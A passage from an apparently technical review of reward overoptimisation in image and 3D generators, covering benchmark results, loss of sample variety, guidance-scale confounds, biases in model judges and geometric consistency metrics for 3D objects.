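HPS looks like a poor choice of reward from the training curves, but results on a separate benchmark, WISE, complicate that picture. Its 1,000 prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Hong and colleagues used WISE to test two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The last row shows T2I-R1, an existing method that combines HPS, the detector, ORM and a question-answering model.

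| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| Detector | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4395 | 0.4445 | 0.5170 | 0.5435 |
| ORM | 0.3210 | 0.4750 | 0.5060 | 0.4420 | 0.5800 | 0.5975 |
| HPS + detector | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.5960 | 0.4780 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 |
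| T2I-R1 | 0.3370 | 0.4945 | 0.5675 | 0.4655 | 0.5925 | 0.6730 |

Every reward, including HPS, improved the small model on all three measures. In the large model, HPS raised aesthetics but lowered realism by 0.0725 and consistency by 0.0180. With 1,000 prompts and scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of a difference between two averages is at most about 0.022. The fall in realism is more than three times that, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. The fall in consistency could easily be noise. This calculation doesn't cover random variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

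One possible explanation is that training on HPS pushes any generator towards the same look. The two models started far apart on realism, at 0.3550 and 0.5470, but ended at 0.4515 and 0.4745 after training on HPS. Under each of the other rewards, a gap of 0.09 to 0.11 remained. If GPT-4o rates the HPS look at about 0.46 for realism, adopting it would help a weak generator and harm a strong one. This explanation would also fit HPSv2's training data, most of which came from older generators. Consistency didn't converge, but a reward that mostly measures looks probably wouldn't teach a generator about subjects such as mooncakes. With only two models, the similar final realism scores could also be a coincidence.

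The large model may instead have moved further from its starting point in the same training time. Both models could follow the curve Gao and colleagues found, with realism rising and then falling, and Hong and colleagues may have tested the small model before the peak and the large one after it. They don't say which checkpoints they tested or how far each model had moved.

The judge could also be responsible for part of the difference. GPT-4o may give a sharp, colourful picture some credit for realism, which would inflate the small model's gain. Hong and colleagues also used two other automatic benchmarks, with these results for HPS training:

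| Measure | 1B untuned | 1B after HPS | 7B untuned | 7B after HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (LMM4LMM) | 0.4056 | 0.4240 | 0.4390 | 0.4360 |
| Correspondence to prompt (LMM4LMM) | 0.5058 | 0.5067 | 0.5416 | 0.5205 |
| Faithfulness (EvalAlign) | 0.7642 | 0.7569 | 0.8694 | 0.8538 |

LMM4LMM's perception score covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics, and its results roughly match those from WISE. EvalAlign's faithfulness score, which measures whether a picture's content matches reality, fell slightly for both models. So the small model's images probably became better looking, but whether they became more realistic depends on which score is used. For the large model, only aesthetics improved of these measures.

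People didn't rate any of these pictures, and the data can't show which explanation is right. It would help to score several checkpoints of both models and plot realism against the HPS score. If HPS pushes images towards a particular look, the two curves should approach the same level from opposite sides. If the large model was simply optimized too far, its realism should rise at first, and the small model's should eventually fall.

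HPS and the detector each lowered the large model's realism when used alone, but together they raised it slightly, to 0.5697, and gave better aesthetics than HPS alone. Perhaps each reward blocks the easiest way to exploit the other, since a vivid background doesn't raise the detector score and a plain, centred object does little to raise the HPS score. The gain over the untuned model is only about one standard error, so the safer conclusion is that the combination avoided the loss of realism. The EvalAlign results can't confirm this because the paper prints identical figures for the 7B detector run and the combined run, both with and without ArtifactReward, which looks like a copying error.

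### Better counts, worse pictures

A reward can also be accurate and still lead to worse pictures. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in GRPO, which gives every denoising step the same advantage. At each step, the method finishes the image without further randomness and scores the result. The step's reward is the change in score it caused, R_{t−1} − R_t, where R_t is the score of the image finished from time t.

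Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, was trained separately on three rewards: GenEval's check of which objects appear and how many, the accuracy of text in the images, and PickScore. The table compares the paper's method with ordinary Flow-GRPO. DeQA is measured on a separate set of prompts.

| Target reward | Measure | Untuned | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | target | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
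| GenEval | DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Text accuracy | target | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Text accuracy | DeQA | 4.07 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| PickScore | target | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 |
| PickScore | DeQA | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

When trained on GenEval, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score by 0.32 and lowered DeQA by only 0.06. DenseGRPO's GenEval score was 0.02 higher than Flow-GRPO's, but its DeQA score was 0.18 lower. When trained on PickScore, Flow-GRPO improved DeQA, while DenseGRPO left it about where it began. This compares two methods rather than successive points in one run, but overoptimisation would produce the same pattern.

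Deng and colleagues show examples with the right number of objects but worse image quality. They suggest that a more precise training signal makes it easier to overfit the reward model. Their method also changes how much noise the sampler adds at each step. It moved the generator slightly further from the original model than Flow-GRPO did, and this larger shift may explain part of the damage.

GenEval's reward doesn't include image quality, so a model loses no reward when quality declines. DeQA scores did fall in this case, but DeQA would be a poor way to detect malformed objects. In Hong and colleagues' paired test, it scored the clean picture higher in only 104 of 202 pairs, about what guessing would give.

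### Less variety between samples

Optimisation also makes the pictures for a given prompt more alike, which is invisible to anyone who looks at one sample per prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, measured this on two generators by producing 40 images for each of 40 prompts, with the same random seeds before and after tuning. They used three main kinds of measure:

- DreamSim diversity is the average squared distance between pairs of images for the same prompt. The distance comes from a network trained on human judgements of similarity.
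- Recall is the share of the untuned generator's range that the tuned generator still covers.
- The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set, so a set made up of four equally common and entirely different pictures, each repeated many times, would score 4.

The results below are for GRPO without a KL penalty.

| Generator | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
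|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | untuned | 0.748 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | 0.380 | 0.20 | 36.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2 | 0.425 | 0.29 | 40.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | untuned | 0.647 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 0.376 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv2 | 0.387 | 0.07 | 33.8 |

DreamSim diversity fell by 40 to 49 per cent and the Vendi score by about half. In the published samples, the tuned generators repeat the same animal breeds, poses and backgrounds.

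The recall figures overstate the loss of variety, because recall also falls when images differ from the untuned generator's without being less varied. The untuned generators score 1.00 because recall compares them with themselves. CADS, a sampling method that makes Stable Diffusion 1.5's images more varied without training, scores only 0.66.

The training prompts may also exaggerate the loss of diversity. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they covered just 45 common animals, which puts little pressure on a generator to stay versatile. But in a larger test of 100 prompts, DreamSim diversity still fell from 0.751 to 0.414 under PickScore and to 0.432 under HPSv2.

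Some narrowing would happen even with a perfect reward. Suppose a generator draws two breeds of dog equally often, and people like one slightly more, so that their images score 0.285 and 0.280. Under the formula for the ideal optimum, the favoured breed makes up 73 per cent of the output at β = 0.005 and 99.3 per cent at β = 0.001. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring image remains.

Policy-gradient training makes this loss of variety hard to reverse because it uses only images the current generator produces. Once the less favoured breed stops appearing, training has no samples of it to reinforce. The KL penalty has the same limitation because it also relies on the current generator's samples.

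Lost variety does not prove reward hacking. Someone who wants one good picture per prompt may not mind it, but it is harmful in a tool that offers users several alternatives or a generator that supplies training data, because variety is part of what those systems are meant to provide.

### The order in which the signs appear

None of these studies timed all the signs within one run, so any order has to be pieced together from different generators and rewards.

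Images seem to lose variety early. Liu, Li and colleagues plotted the spread of images during GRPO training, and it shrank steadily throughout. The images probably also become glossier and more strongly coloured over the same period, though they may still be improving in other ways.

Image quality levels off before the reward does. *ReDiF* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train generators that need only a few denoising steps, and most of the improvement came in the first 10 of 20 epochs. With rewards based on the meaning of the image, the score stayed high or kept rising after the samples had stopped improving. This happened later with rewards that constrained the image more completely. According to the paper, the reward alone doesn't determine when overoptimisation begins, so a safe stopping point from one project may not suit another.

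Images become severely saturated and lose the prompt's subject late in the sequence. Duplicated limbs and fused objects may be present from the start, so they have no clear place in it.

Generating images from the same prompts and seeds at every checkpoint, with perhaps 16 per prompt, helps catch the early signs. A grid of these images shows changes in colour and variety, and viewing a few at full size can reveal fine patterns and malformed objects. Some prompts should describe things that are likely to score poorly, such as fog, muted colours or an almost empty room. If the prompts for fog start producing vivid images, the reward has begun to override the prompt, even if the images are attractive.

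## Testing whether a higher image score is a real improvement

A grid of checkpoints shows that a generator's images have changed, but not always whether they have improved. The checks below start with the easiest to run, and each can catch errors that the earlier ones miss. They all need images from the tuned and untuned generators for the same prompts and random seeds, and the prompts should not have been used in training.

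### Plotting the target against held-out rewards

The easiest check is to score every saved checkpoint with the target reward and at least two held-out rewards, then plot the held-out scores against the target score rather than against training steps. If a held-out score levels off or falls while the target score keeps rising, the model has probably begun to exploit an error specific to the target reward. Hong and colleagues' HPS run, in which PickScore never rose consistently, would have failed this check.

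The scores use different units, so their raw gains aren't directly comparable. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of that score across the untuned generator's images puts them on a common scale.

A held-out reward also must not influence any decision about the run. Someone who uses PickScore to choose the learning rate or the final checkpoint is optimizing for it too, so its score will look better than it should.

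### Whether the held-out rewards are independent

A held-out reward helps only if its errors differ from the target's. Suppose the two scores are

r_target = q + b + e_1

r_held-out = q + b + e_2

where q is the quality that people would report, b is a bias that both reward models share, and e_1 and e_2 are their separate errors. Let all four be independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If optimisation then selects images by the target reward, the expected gain in the held-out reward is two thirds of the gain in the target, but q gains only one third. Half of the held-out gain is shared bias. Averaging ten held-out rewards of this kind would give the same two thirds, because averaging cancels the separate errors and leaves b.

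Reward models can share a bias for many reasons. They may be built on CLIP or trained on pictures from the same generators, and HPSv3's training data includes photographs chosen with another reward model. Annotators on different projects may also share tastes, such as a liking for strong colour at first glance.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked part of a picture. The researchers generated 16 candidates for each training prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then tuned the inpainting model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred image more likely and the rejected one less likely. They repeated this with nine public reward models and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. As an outside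 judge, GPT-4 graded each result out of 100 for looks, structure and match to the prompt.

The table shows four of the scores for BrushNet on one benchmark.

| Source of the training pairs | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | PickScore | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 27.51 | 5.75 | 22.13 | 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 5.98 | 22.14 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 5.75 | 22.25 | 82.7 |
| Average rank from all nine | 27.80 | 6.07 | 22.23 | 82.2 |

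Training on HPSv2's choices increased HPSv3 scores too but barely raised GPT-4's ratings. Training on PickScore's choices lowered HPSv2 scores but raised GPT-4's ratings the most. Anyone who used HPSv2 as the only held-out reward would have rejected that run, so a falling held-out score isn't proof of reward hacking either.

HPSv2 looked much better with FLUX.1 Fill than with BrushNet. The FLUX.1 Fill model trained on HPSv2's choices came first or second in nine of 12 comparisons on public reward models, and GPT-4 also ranked it first. The BrushNet model came first or second in four of 12, and two of those four scores came from HPSv2 itself.

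The clearest warning came from longer runs, in which Shen and colleagues increased the number of candidates and the amount of training. Models trained on HPSv2's choices kept improving on HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, but their GPT-4 score fell markedly in the later stages. The researchers suspect a bias common to the public reward models, but they didn't test this directly and had no people rate the images. The runs also differed in strength. For BrushNet, the learning rate was 100 times as high with HPSv2 as with PickScore, so the late fall can't show which reward is safer, only that four rewards can rise together while another score falls.

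In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the bias by having GPT-4 grade the brightness, composition and colour of the tuned models' images. For BrushNet, the average colour grade was 81.3 after training on HPSv2's choices and 70.6 after training on PickScore's. For FLUX.1 Fill, the averages were much closer, at 71.0 and 69.8. The comparison left out the untuned models, so it can't show whether HPSv2 made the colours stronger or PickScore made them duller.

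They then graded 1,000 pairs from the training data of each reward model. In HPSv2's data, the preferred image scored higher than the rejected one by 4.1 points on colour, 3.6 on composition and 1.4 on brightness. In PickScore's data, all three differences were close to zero. This could explain why HPSv2 gives higher scores to vivid, detailed pictures, but not why PickScore would favour muted colour, because neutral data should produce no colour preference.

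HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, yet they respond differently to colour, so comparing the encoders behind two rewards isn't enough to tell whether the rewards are independent. It is better to test this directly by changing only the saturation, brightness or sharpness of 100 ordinary images and scoring every version with both models. If both scores rise with saturation, neither model can be used to check the other for oversaturation. The test finds only biases related to the properties that the tester chose to vary.

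### Matching the guidance scale

Raising the guidance scale increases most reward scores and requires no training. So when a tuned generator outscores the untuned one at its default guidance scale, a user might be able to get the same gain by raising the untuned generator's scale. *Guidance Matters* (2026) examines this problem for sampling methods proposed as improvements on ordinary classifier-free guidance.

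With Stable Diffusion XL and the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, even though the picture had begun to deteriorate. Across 100 prompts, HPSv2, ImageReward and the CLIP score rose with the guidance scale over this range. The aesthetic score and PickScore did not, although the paper elsewhere lists PickScore among the affected metrics.

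The researchers ran two small tests of how scores varied with saturation. In the first, they varied the saturation of 20 COCO photographs and calculated a rank correlation between saturation and score for each photograph. HPSv2 and ImageReward each had a significant positive correlation for 14 of the 20. In the second, they generated images for 20 prompts at several guidance scales and found significant positive correlations for 15 prompts with HPSv2 and 12 with ImageReward.

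The photographs give cleaner evidence than the generated images, where composition and match to the prompt changed along with colour. But a rank correlation shows only the direction of the relationship, not the size of the effect. People also tend to like colourful pictures, so the score would be in error if it kept rising after people began to find the colour excessive. Finding that point would require human ratings of the same photographs.

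Part of the gain from guidance is also real. On OneIG-Bench, another automatic benchmark, raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 10 improved Stable Diffusion XL's score for prompt match from 0.564 to 0.594, while diversity fell from 0.440 to 0.404. A reward model that measures prompt match should reflect some of the improvement in prompt match.

To make the comparison fair, *Guidance Matters* estimates how much ordinary guidance is hidden in each method. Let Δ = ε̂(x_t, y) − ε̂(x_t) be the direction in which guidance pushes the noise estimate, and let v be the total push that a method applies, measured from the prompt-free estimate. The effective guidance scale at that step is

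γ_e = (v · Δ) / ‖Δ‖²

In two dimensions, if Δ is (1, 0) and the method's push is (8, 3), the effective scale γ_e is 8, and ordinary guidance can't reproduce the remainder, (0, 3). The paper averages γ_e over all denoising steps, then compares each method with ordinary guidance at that average scale.

The study tested eight methods, seven from earlier papers and one, TDG, that the researchers built to show how easily the usual evaluation can mislead. None of the eight tunes a generator on a reward, so the results concern the baseline, not reward tuning. The table gives win rates for Stable Diffusion XL on 3,200 prompts, first against ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 and then against ordinary guidance at the matched scale. The last two columns average the win rates on HPSv2, ImageReward, the aesthetic score, PickScore and the CLIP score.

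| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2, at 5.5 | HPSv2, matched | Five metrics, at 5.5 | Five metrics, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% | 48% |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 47% | 42% |
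| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% | 41% |

On HPSv2, win rates fall after matching for six of the seven published methods. Three methods averaged a win rate of at least 60 per cent across the five metrics before matching, but only Z-Sampling did afterwards.

The paper concludes that simply raising the guidance scale can compete with most of the methods. On HPSv2, the advantage of five published methods shrinks after matching, but they still win 64 to 72 per cent of comparisons, and with 3,200 prompts the standard error is below one percentage point. These results support a weaker claim, so the paper's conclusion depends on the other four metrics.

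The most instructive case is TDG, which blanks out half of the prompt's tokens to get a weakened noise estimate, then pushes the image away from that estimate. The researchers chose the settings with the best HPSv2 win rate. TDG won 67 per cent of comparisons with those settings, but lost slightly more than half when the guidance scales were matched.

APG has the opposite problem. Its developers designed it to remove oversaturation, but it loses more than four in five comparisons on HPSv2. Selecting methods by HPSv2 may therefore mean rejecting a remedy for a known defect. This result needs some caution. On a smaller set of 100 prompts, APG won only 20 per cent of comparisons but had a higher average score than the baseline (28.70 against 28.51), which is odd, though possible if its few wins were large.

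Some of the paper's other figures are also hard to trust. Its average scores for the 3,200 prompts are identical to those for the 100 prompts, which looks like a copying error. On COCO captions, ordinary guidance has an FID of 13.6 at a scale of 5.5 and 16.1 at 9.0, but only 14.2 at 10.8, so something other than the scale, perhaps the sampler, probably changed between runs. The paper has no human comparison, so its claim that image quality falls rests on examples and FID. Newer reward models don't seem to avoid the problem. On HPSv3, all eight win rates fell after matching, although with 100 prompts the smaller falls could be noise.

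A practical test of a reward-tuned generator is to sample the untuned generator at several guidance scales, such as 5, 7.5, 10 and 15, and use the best of them as the baseline. If the untuned generator matches the tuned one's score at a higher scale, with similar-looking images, the tuning has added little. This test would not catch a glossy style that guidance doesn't produce.

### Measuring colour, variety and defects

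Simple measurements of the images avoid the reward models' biases. A pixel's saturation is the gap between its largest and smallest colour values, divided by the largest, so a pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 100 has a saturation of 0.5. Nearly black pixels can have very high saturation without looking colourful, so it helps to leave them out. The share of pixels at the maximum value reveals overexposure. Subtracting a blurred copy of the image leaves the fine detail, and the variance of that detail shows whether the generator has started adding texture.

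The fog and muted-colour prompts suggested earlier are the most informative to measure. The DreamSim distance between images from the same prompt is a good measure of variety, as in the earlier GRPO tests.

Defects are harder to measure automatically, because the best detector in Hong and colleagues' test was right on only 80 per cent of pairs. A person who doesn't know which generator made each image can count defects instead, but this too needs a large sample. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between defect rates of 10 and 15 per cent requires about 680 images from each generator. Even if no defects appear in 200 images, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent.

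### Running a blind human comparison

People should compare images from the tuned generator with images from the untuned one set to its best guidance scale. The prompts should be drawn at random from a list fixed in advance, and each generator should make one image per prompt, with no bad results discarded. People should see each pair side by side in random order, at full size and without labels.

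Asking people only which image they prefer can hide a trade-off. In Hong and colleagues' larger model, for example, training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered realism. Asking separately about appeal, realism and match to the prompt would reveal this, as long as people answer all three questions about the same pair of images. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that earlier pairwise tests of model judges had instead used different images for different tasks.

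Allowing ties also matters, because it shows how often people see no difference. Shen and colleagues allowed them in a blind study with 30 volunteers. Their tuned version of FLUX.1 Fill beat PowerPaint, an older inpainting model, in 47 per cent of comparisons, lost in 18 per cent and tied in 35 per cent. If the volunteers had been forced to choose and had split the ties evenly, the result would have been about 65 to 35. The study tested only models trained on the average rank from all nine reward models, and left out those trained on HPSv2 alone, which had prompted the suspicion of reward hacking.

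How much a preference test can show depends on the number of comparisons. If people prefer the tuned generator in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 0.049. The 95 per cent interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or about 50 to 70 per cent, so the tuned generator could be clearly better or hardly better at all. If people had no preference, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be 5.7 per cent by an exact test. With 240 wins in 400, the interval narrows to 55 to 65 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true preference of 55 per cent requires nearly 800 comparisons.

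These figures assume independent comparisons, and many studies collect several answers about each pair. If m people judge every pair and their answers have a correlation ρ, then n answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 answers, ten people per pair and a correlation of 0.3, that is only 27, and the interval around 60 per cent widens to roughly 41 to 79. Adding prompts is therefore usually better than adding people. In the inpainting study, each comparison between models used 100 pairs, so even 30 answers per pair would leave considerable uncertainty about other prompts.

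Showing raters four images per generator for each prompt lets them notice a loss of variety or a shift in the race of the people shown. Raters can miss small defects when they answer quickly, which is a reason to keep the separate defect count.

### Could a vision-language model replace the people?

Human studies are slow, so there is a reasonable case for using a vision-language model instead. On 500 randomly chosen inpainting pairs, Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices matched those of volunteers 86 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for HPSv2 and 80 per cent for PickScore. A model can also evaluate thousands of pairs using the same instructions.

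A judge that usually agrees with people can still favour the wrong generator if its errors are consistently biased. Suppose people prefer the tuned generator in 43 per cent of pairs, and the judge disagrees with them in 14 per cent, always in favour of the tuned generator's brighter images. The tuned generator's win rate under the judge is then 57 per cent, even though the judge agrees with people 86 per cent of the time. Random errors couldn't reverse the result like this, but training on a reward tends to change images in one direction, so the judge's errors may not be random.

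Judges do have biases of this kind. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, asked eight vision-language models to score how well 500 generated images matched their prompts, then altered the images without changing the content and asked again. Brightening the images raised the average score from GPT-4.1-mini in all five categories, by 11 per cent for animals and 9 per cent for indoor scenes. The average from GPT-4o rose in three categories and fell in two. Writing the prompt across the image raised the scores from every judge in every category. For indoor scenes, the average from GPT-4o rose from 1.14 to 1.64.

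Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes did little to help. Brightening the images raised the average score it gave by 5.9 per cent with the standard instructions and by 6.2 per cent with the added warning. In pairwise comparisons, altering one set of images changed which set was preferred in four of the five categories.

Many of the shifts are small in absolute terms (the 11 per cent rise is from 1.02 to 1.13), and the study covered only how well images matched the prompt, not how appealing they were. The judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be more reliable, but that needs testing, since larger models in this study were not consistently harder to fool.

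If GPT-4 is also biased towards bright images, the bias should have raised its scores for the long HPSv2 runs in the inpainting results, so the low scores are harder to dismiss. The same bias would make a GPT-4 judgement in favour of a brightened model much less convincing.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) cites recent evidence that judges can be highly consistent across repeated evaluations and still have a strong position bias. Evaluators should therefore have each pair of images judged in both orders and count the result as a tie if the preferred image changes.

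A model judge is useful for screening checkpoints and choosing which comparisons to test in a human study. Before relying on it for more than that, researchers should have people judge a few hundred pairs from the same run and check that the model's errors do not mostly favour one generator. Yuan and colleagues, who rely heavily on GPT-4 and Qwen3-VL as judges, accept that such models "cannot fully replace human judgments".

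### Who chose the images, and who gains

The images in a paper are usually selected. If 2 per cent of a generator's images have a severe defect, someone who looks through 200 will find about four, which is enough for a figure. The same 200 images could also supply a figure with no defects. Selected examples can therefore show that a failure happens, but estimating how often it happens requires a random sample.

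The researchers' interests also matter, because papers that diagnose reward hacking often propose a fix for it. Hong and colleagues offer a defect detector, Wang and colleagues offer win rates, and Kim and Sim offer a flattened reward. Their diagnoses can still be right, but they also chose the failing baseline and how long to train it.

The conflict of interest is less obvious in *Guidance Matters*, which presents its own method as a decoy. But the paper appears to share four authors, judging by their e-mail addresses, with Z-Sampling, the published method that holds up best after the correction. Z-Sampling also led before the correction, so the shared authorship doesn't justify rejecting the result, but it is a reason for another group to replicate it.

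In the two inpainting studies, the same researchers assessed their method differently when they proposed a new one. In 2025, Shen and colleagues credited their average of nine rankings with resisting reward hacking. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported that this average was still vulnerable and proposed a replacement. The replacement raised the GPT-4 score from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill. The standard deviations reported for the original average were 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, so the BrushNet gain could easily be noise.

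The researchers also tried weighting each reward model by the score GPT-4 gave the inpainting model trained on that reward model's choices, then used GPT-4 to evaluate the result. The weighted version did better in this evaluation, as expected, since GPT-4's scores had helped set the weights. The researchers warn that this weighting may make reward hacking worse.

A fair test of a method for reducing reward hacking compares it with the baseline at the same target score, with both tuned equally carefully. The most convincing papers also release every image generated for a fixed list of prompts, so readers can choose their own examples.

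### Reading the results together

| Pattern | Most likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Target rises, held-out rewards stall or fall, people see no gain | The run exploits errors specific to the target | Return to an earlier checkpoint and compare again |
| Target rises, one held-out reward falls, people prefer the tuned images | The held-out reward has a different taste, as HPSv2 and PickScore do for colour | Find out which visible change lowers its score |
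| All scores rise, people disagree | The rewards share a bias | Look for changes in colour, brightness and texture; more rewards of the same kind won't help |
| All scores rise, but the untuned generator matches them at a higher guidance scale | Tuning has mostly reproduced stronger guidance | Use the higher scale as the baseline |
| People find the images more appealing but less realistic or less faithful to the prompt | A trade-off | Judge it against the objective stated before the run |
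| People prefer single images, but variety falls | Better individual pictures from a narrower generator | Decide whether users need alternatives |
| Scores and a model judge improve, with no human study | Unresolved | Have people judge a sample from the same run |
| The human interval includes 50 per cent | Too little evidence, which doesn't mean the generators are equal | Add prompts |
| People prefer the tuned images on all three questions at the best guidance scale, and variety and defects are no worse | A real improvement for prompts like those tested | Test other kinds of prompt |

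## Testing the geometry behind a high-scoring 3D object

The checks in the previous section all use pictures, and a 3D object with a poor shape can pass them. Finding the painted folds and extra faces described earlier requires comparing the pictures with the surface underneath, or with one another.

### How well picture scores predict judgements of shape

Two groups of researchers asked people to judge the shape of 3D objects and then checked which automatic scores agreed with their judgments. *Benchmarking and Learning Multi-Dimensional Quality Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced MATE-3D, a set of 1,280 textured objects that eight text-to-3D methods made from 160 prompts. Twenty-one people rated each object from 0 to 10 for geometry, texture, match to the prompt and overall quality, for a total of 107,520 ratings. The geometry rating covered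 shape, contour, size, and any missing or extra parts.

In *Eval3D* (Duggal, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten graduate students in computer vision ranked objects from six methods by how well the texture matched the surface. They watched a colour video of each object beside a video of its surface normals, which are the directions that the parts of the surface face.

| Score | Rank correlation with geometry ratings (MATE-3D) | Agreement with people on texture and surface (Eval3D) |
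|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 0.160 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.412 | – |
| CLIP score | 0.496 | 43.6% |
| Reward3D (DreamReward's reward) | 0.501 | – |
| ImageReward | 0.591 | 44.3% |
| GPT-4V | – | 46.9% |
| HyperScore | 0.782 | – |
| Eval3D's geometric consistency | – | 83.0% |

On the narrower question, the CLIP score, ImageReward and GPT-4V agreed with the annotators about as often as a coin toss would. That could be slightly less than half the time, because the annotators could declare a tie and continuous scores almost never tie. Eval3D's own continuous score agreed with the annotators in 83 per cent of pairs, so at most 17 per cent were ties, and a coin toss would agree in 41.5 to 50 per cent.

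Eval3D leads partly because the annotators judged almost exactly what its measure computes. Even so, its 83.0 per cent agreement with the annotators is close to their 86.8 per cent agreement with one another.

ImageReward does much better on MATE-3D, probably because the question there is broader. A missing leg or a floating lump shows up in a colour picture, but a painted fold looks much like a real one. The eight methods also differ widely in quality. On the simplest prompts, One-2-3-45++ averaged 7.79 for overall quality and the others between 3.20 and 5.26, so a score can correlate with geometry just by being higher for objects from the better method. That doesn't help an optimiser, which compares objects from a single method.

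Reward3D predicts the geometry ratings less well than ImageReward, even though Ye and colleagues made it by fine-tuning ImageReward. Reward3D learned from objects made by MVDream, which isn't among the eight methods, so what it learned may not carry over to them. Its result could also be lower if the test didn't provide the four views and camera positions it normally uses.

### Geometric consistency

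Eval3D has three measures of 3D consistency. The first compares the object's surface with the surface that its colours suggest. The object supplies one normal for each pixel, computed from the faces of its mesh or from the gradient of its density. Depth Anything, a network that estimates depth from a single picture, supplies the other, because a depth map implies a direction for every point. The score is the share of pixels where the two directions are less than 23 degrees apart:

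G = (1/N) Σ_p 1[ arccos(n_p · m_p) < 23° ]

Here n_p is the object's normal at pixel p, m_p is the estimated normal, and N is the number of pixels the object covers. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Duggal and colleagues rendered 120 views around the object and chose the 23-degree threshold using a separate set of validation objects.

Suppose a waffle's grid is only painted on a flat surface. Depth Anything estimates that the grid has grooves whose walls tilt by 40 degrees and cover 30 per cent of the pixels. Because the surface is actually flat, those pixels fail and the waffle scores 70 per cent.

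Smooth, simple shapes get high scores. DreamFusion and Magic3D score 88.3 and 94.1 per cent, above MVDream's 85.8, although their objects look much worse. Duggal and colleagues suspect they score higher because their shapes are simpler and more convex. Shallow wrinkles painted on the surface also pass if they suggest a tilt of less than 23 degrees.

The measure can't detect extra faces on an animal if each face is properly modelled, because the surface then matches the colours everywhere. It can also penalise a correct object if the estimator predicts relief that isn't there. Optimising an object against G would therefore encourage the same false relief as Nabla-R2D3's normal-based reward.

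### Semantic consistency

The second measure follows individual points on the surface from view to view. It uses DINO, an image network trained without labels, whose features are lists of numbers that reflect what each part of a picture depicts. For every vertex v of the object's mesh, Eval3D looks up the feature f_i(v) at the place where the vertex appears in view i. It then computes

S = (1/V) Σ_v 1[ mean_k Var_i( f_ik(v) ) < δ ]

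where V is the number of vertices and f_ik(v) is the k-th number in the feature. The variance is taken across views, then averaged over all the numbers in the feature. A point on an animal's cheek should look like a cheek from every angle. If it seems to belong to one face from the left and another from the right, its features vary and the vertex fails. Vertices visible in fewer than five views don't count, because they would have little chance to vary.

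The threshold δ is the 70th percentile of the variance on the validation objects. If that percentile was taken over vertices, about 70 per cent of the validation vertices passed automatically, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the object is defective.

Duggal and colleagues show a dog generated by ProlificDreamer that has several intersecting heads. Its score is too good because the confusion is confined to the thin seams where the heads meet, which contain few vertices. In another example, the nose of a dog generated by MVDream gets a high variance because other parts hide it from some angles.

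Noise can also raise the semantic consistency score. The method based on Gaussian splatting has the highest semantic consistency of the six, at 84.8 per cent, and the lowest geometric consistency, at 67.9 per cent. Duggal and colleagues show one noisy splatted object whose renders DINO can't meaningfully interpret. Features that are equally uninformative from every side would vary little between views, which may be why such objects score well.

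### Structural consistency

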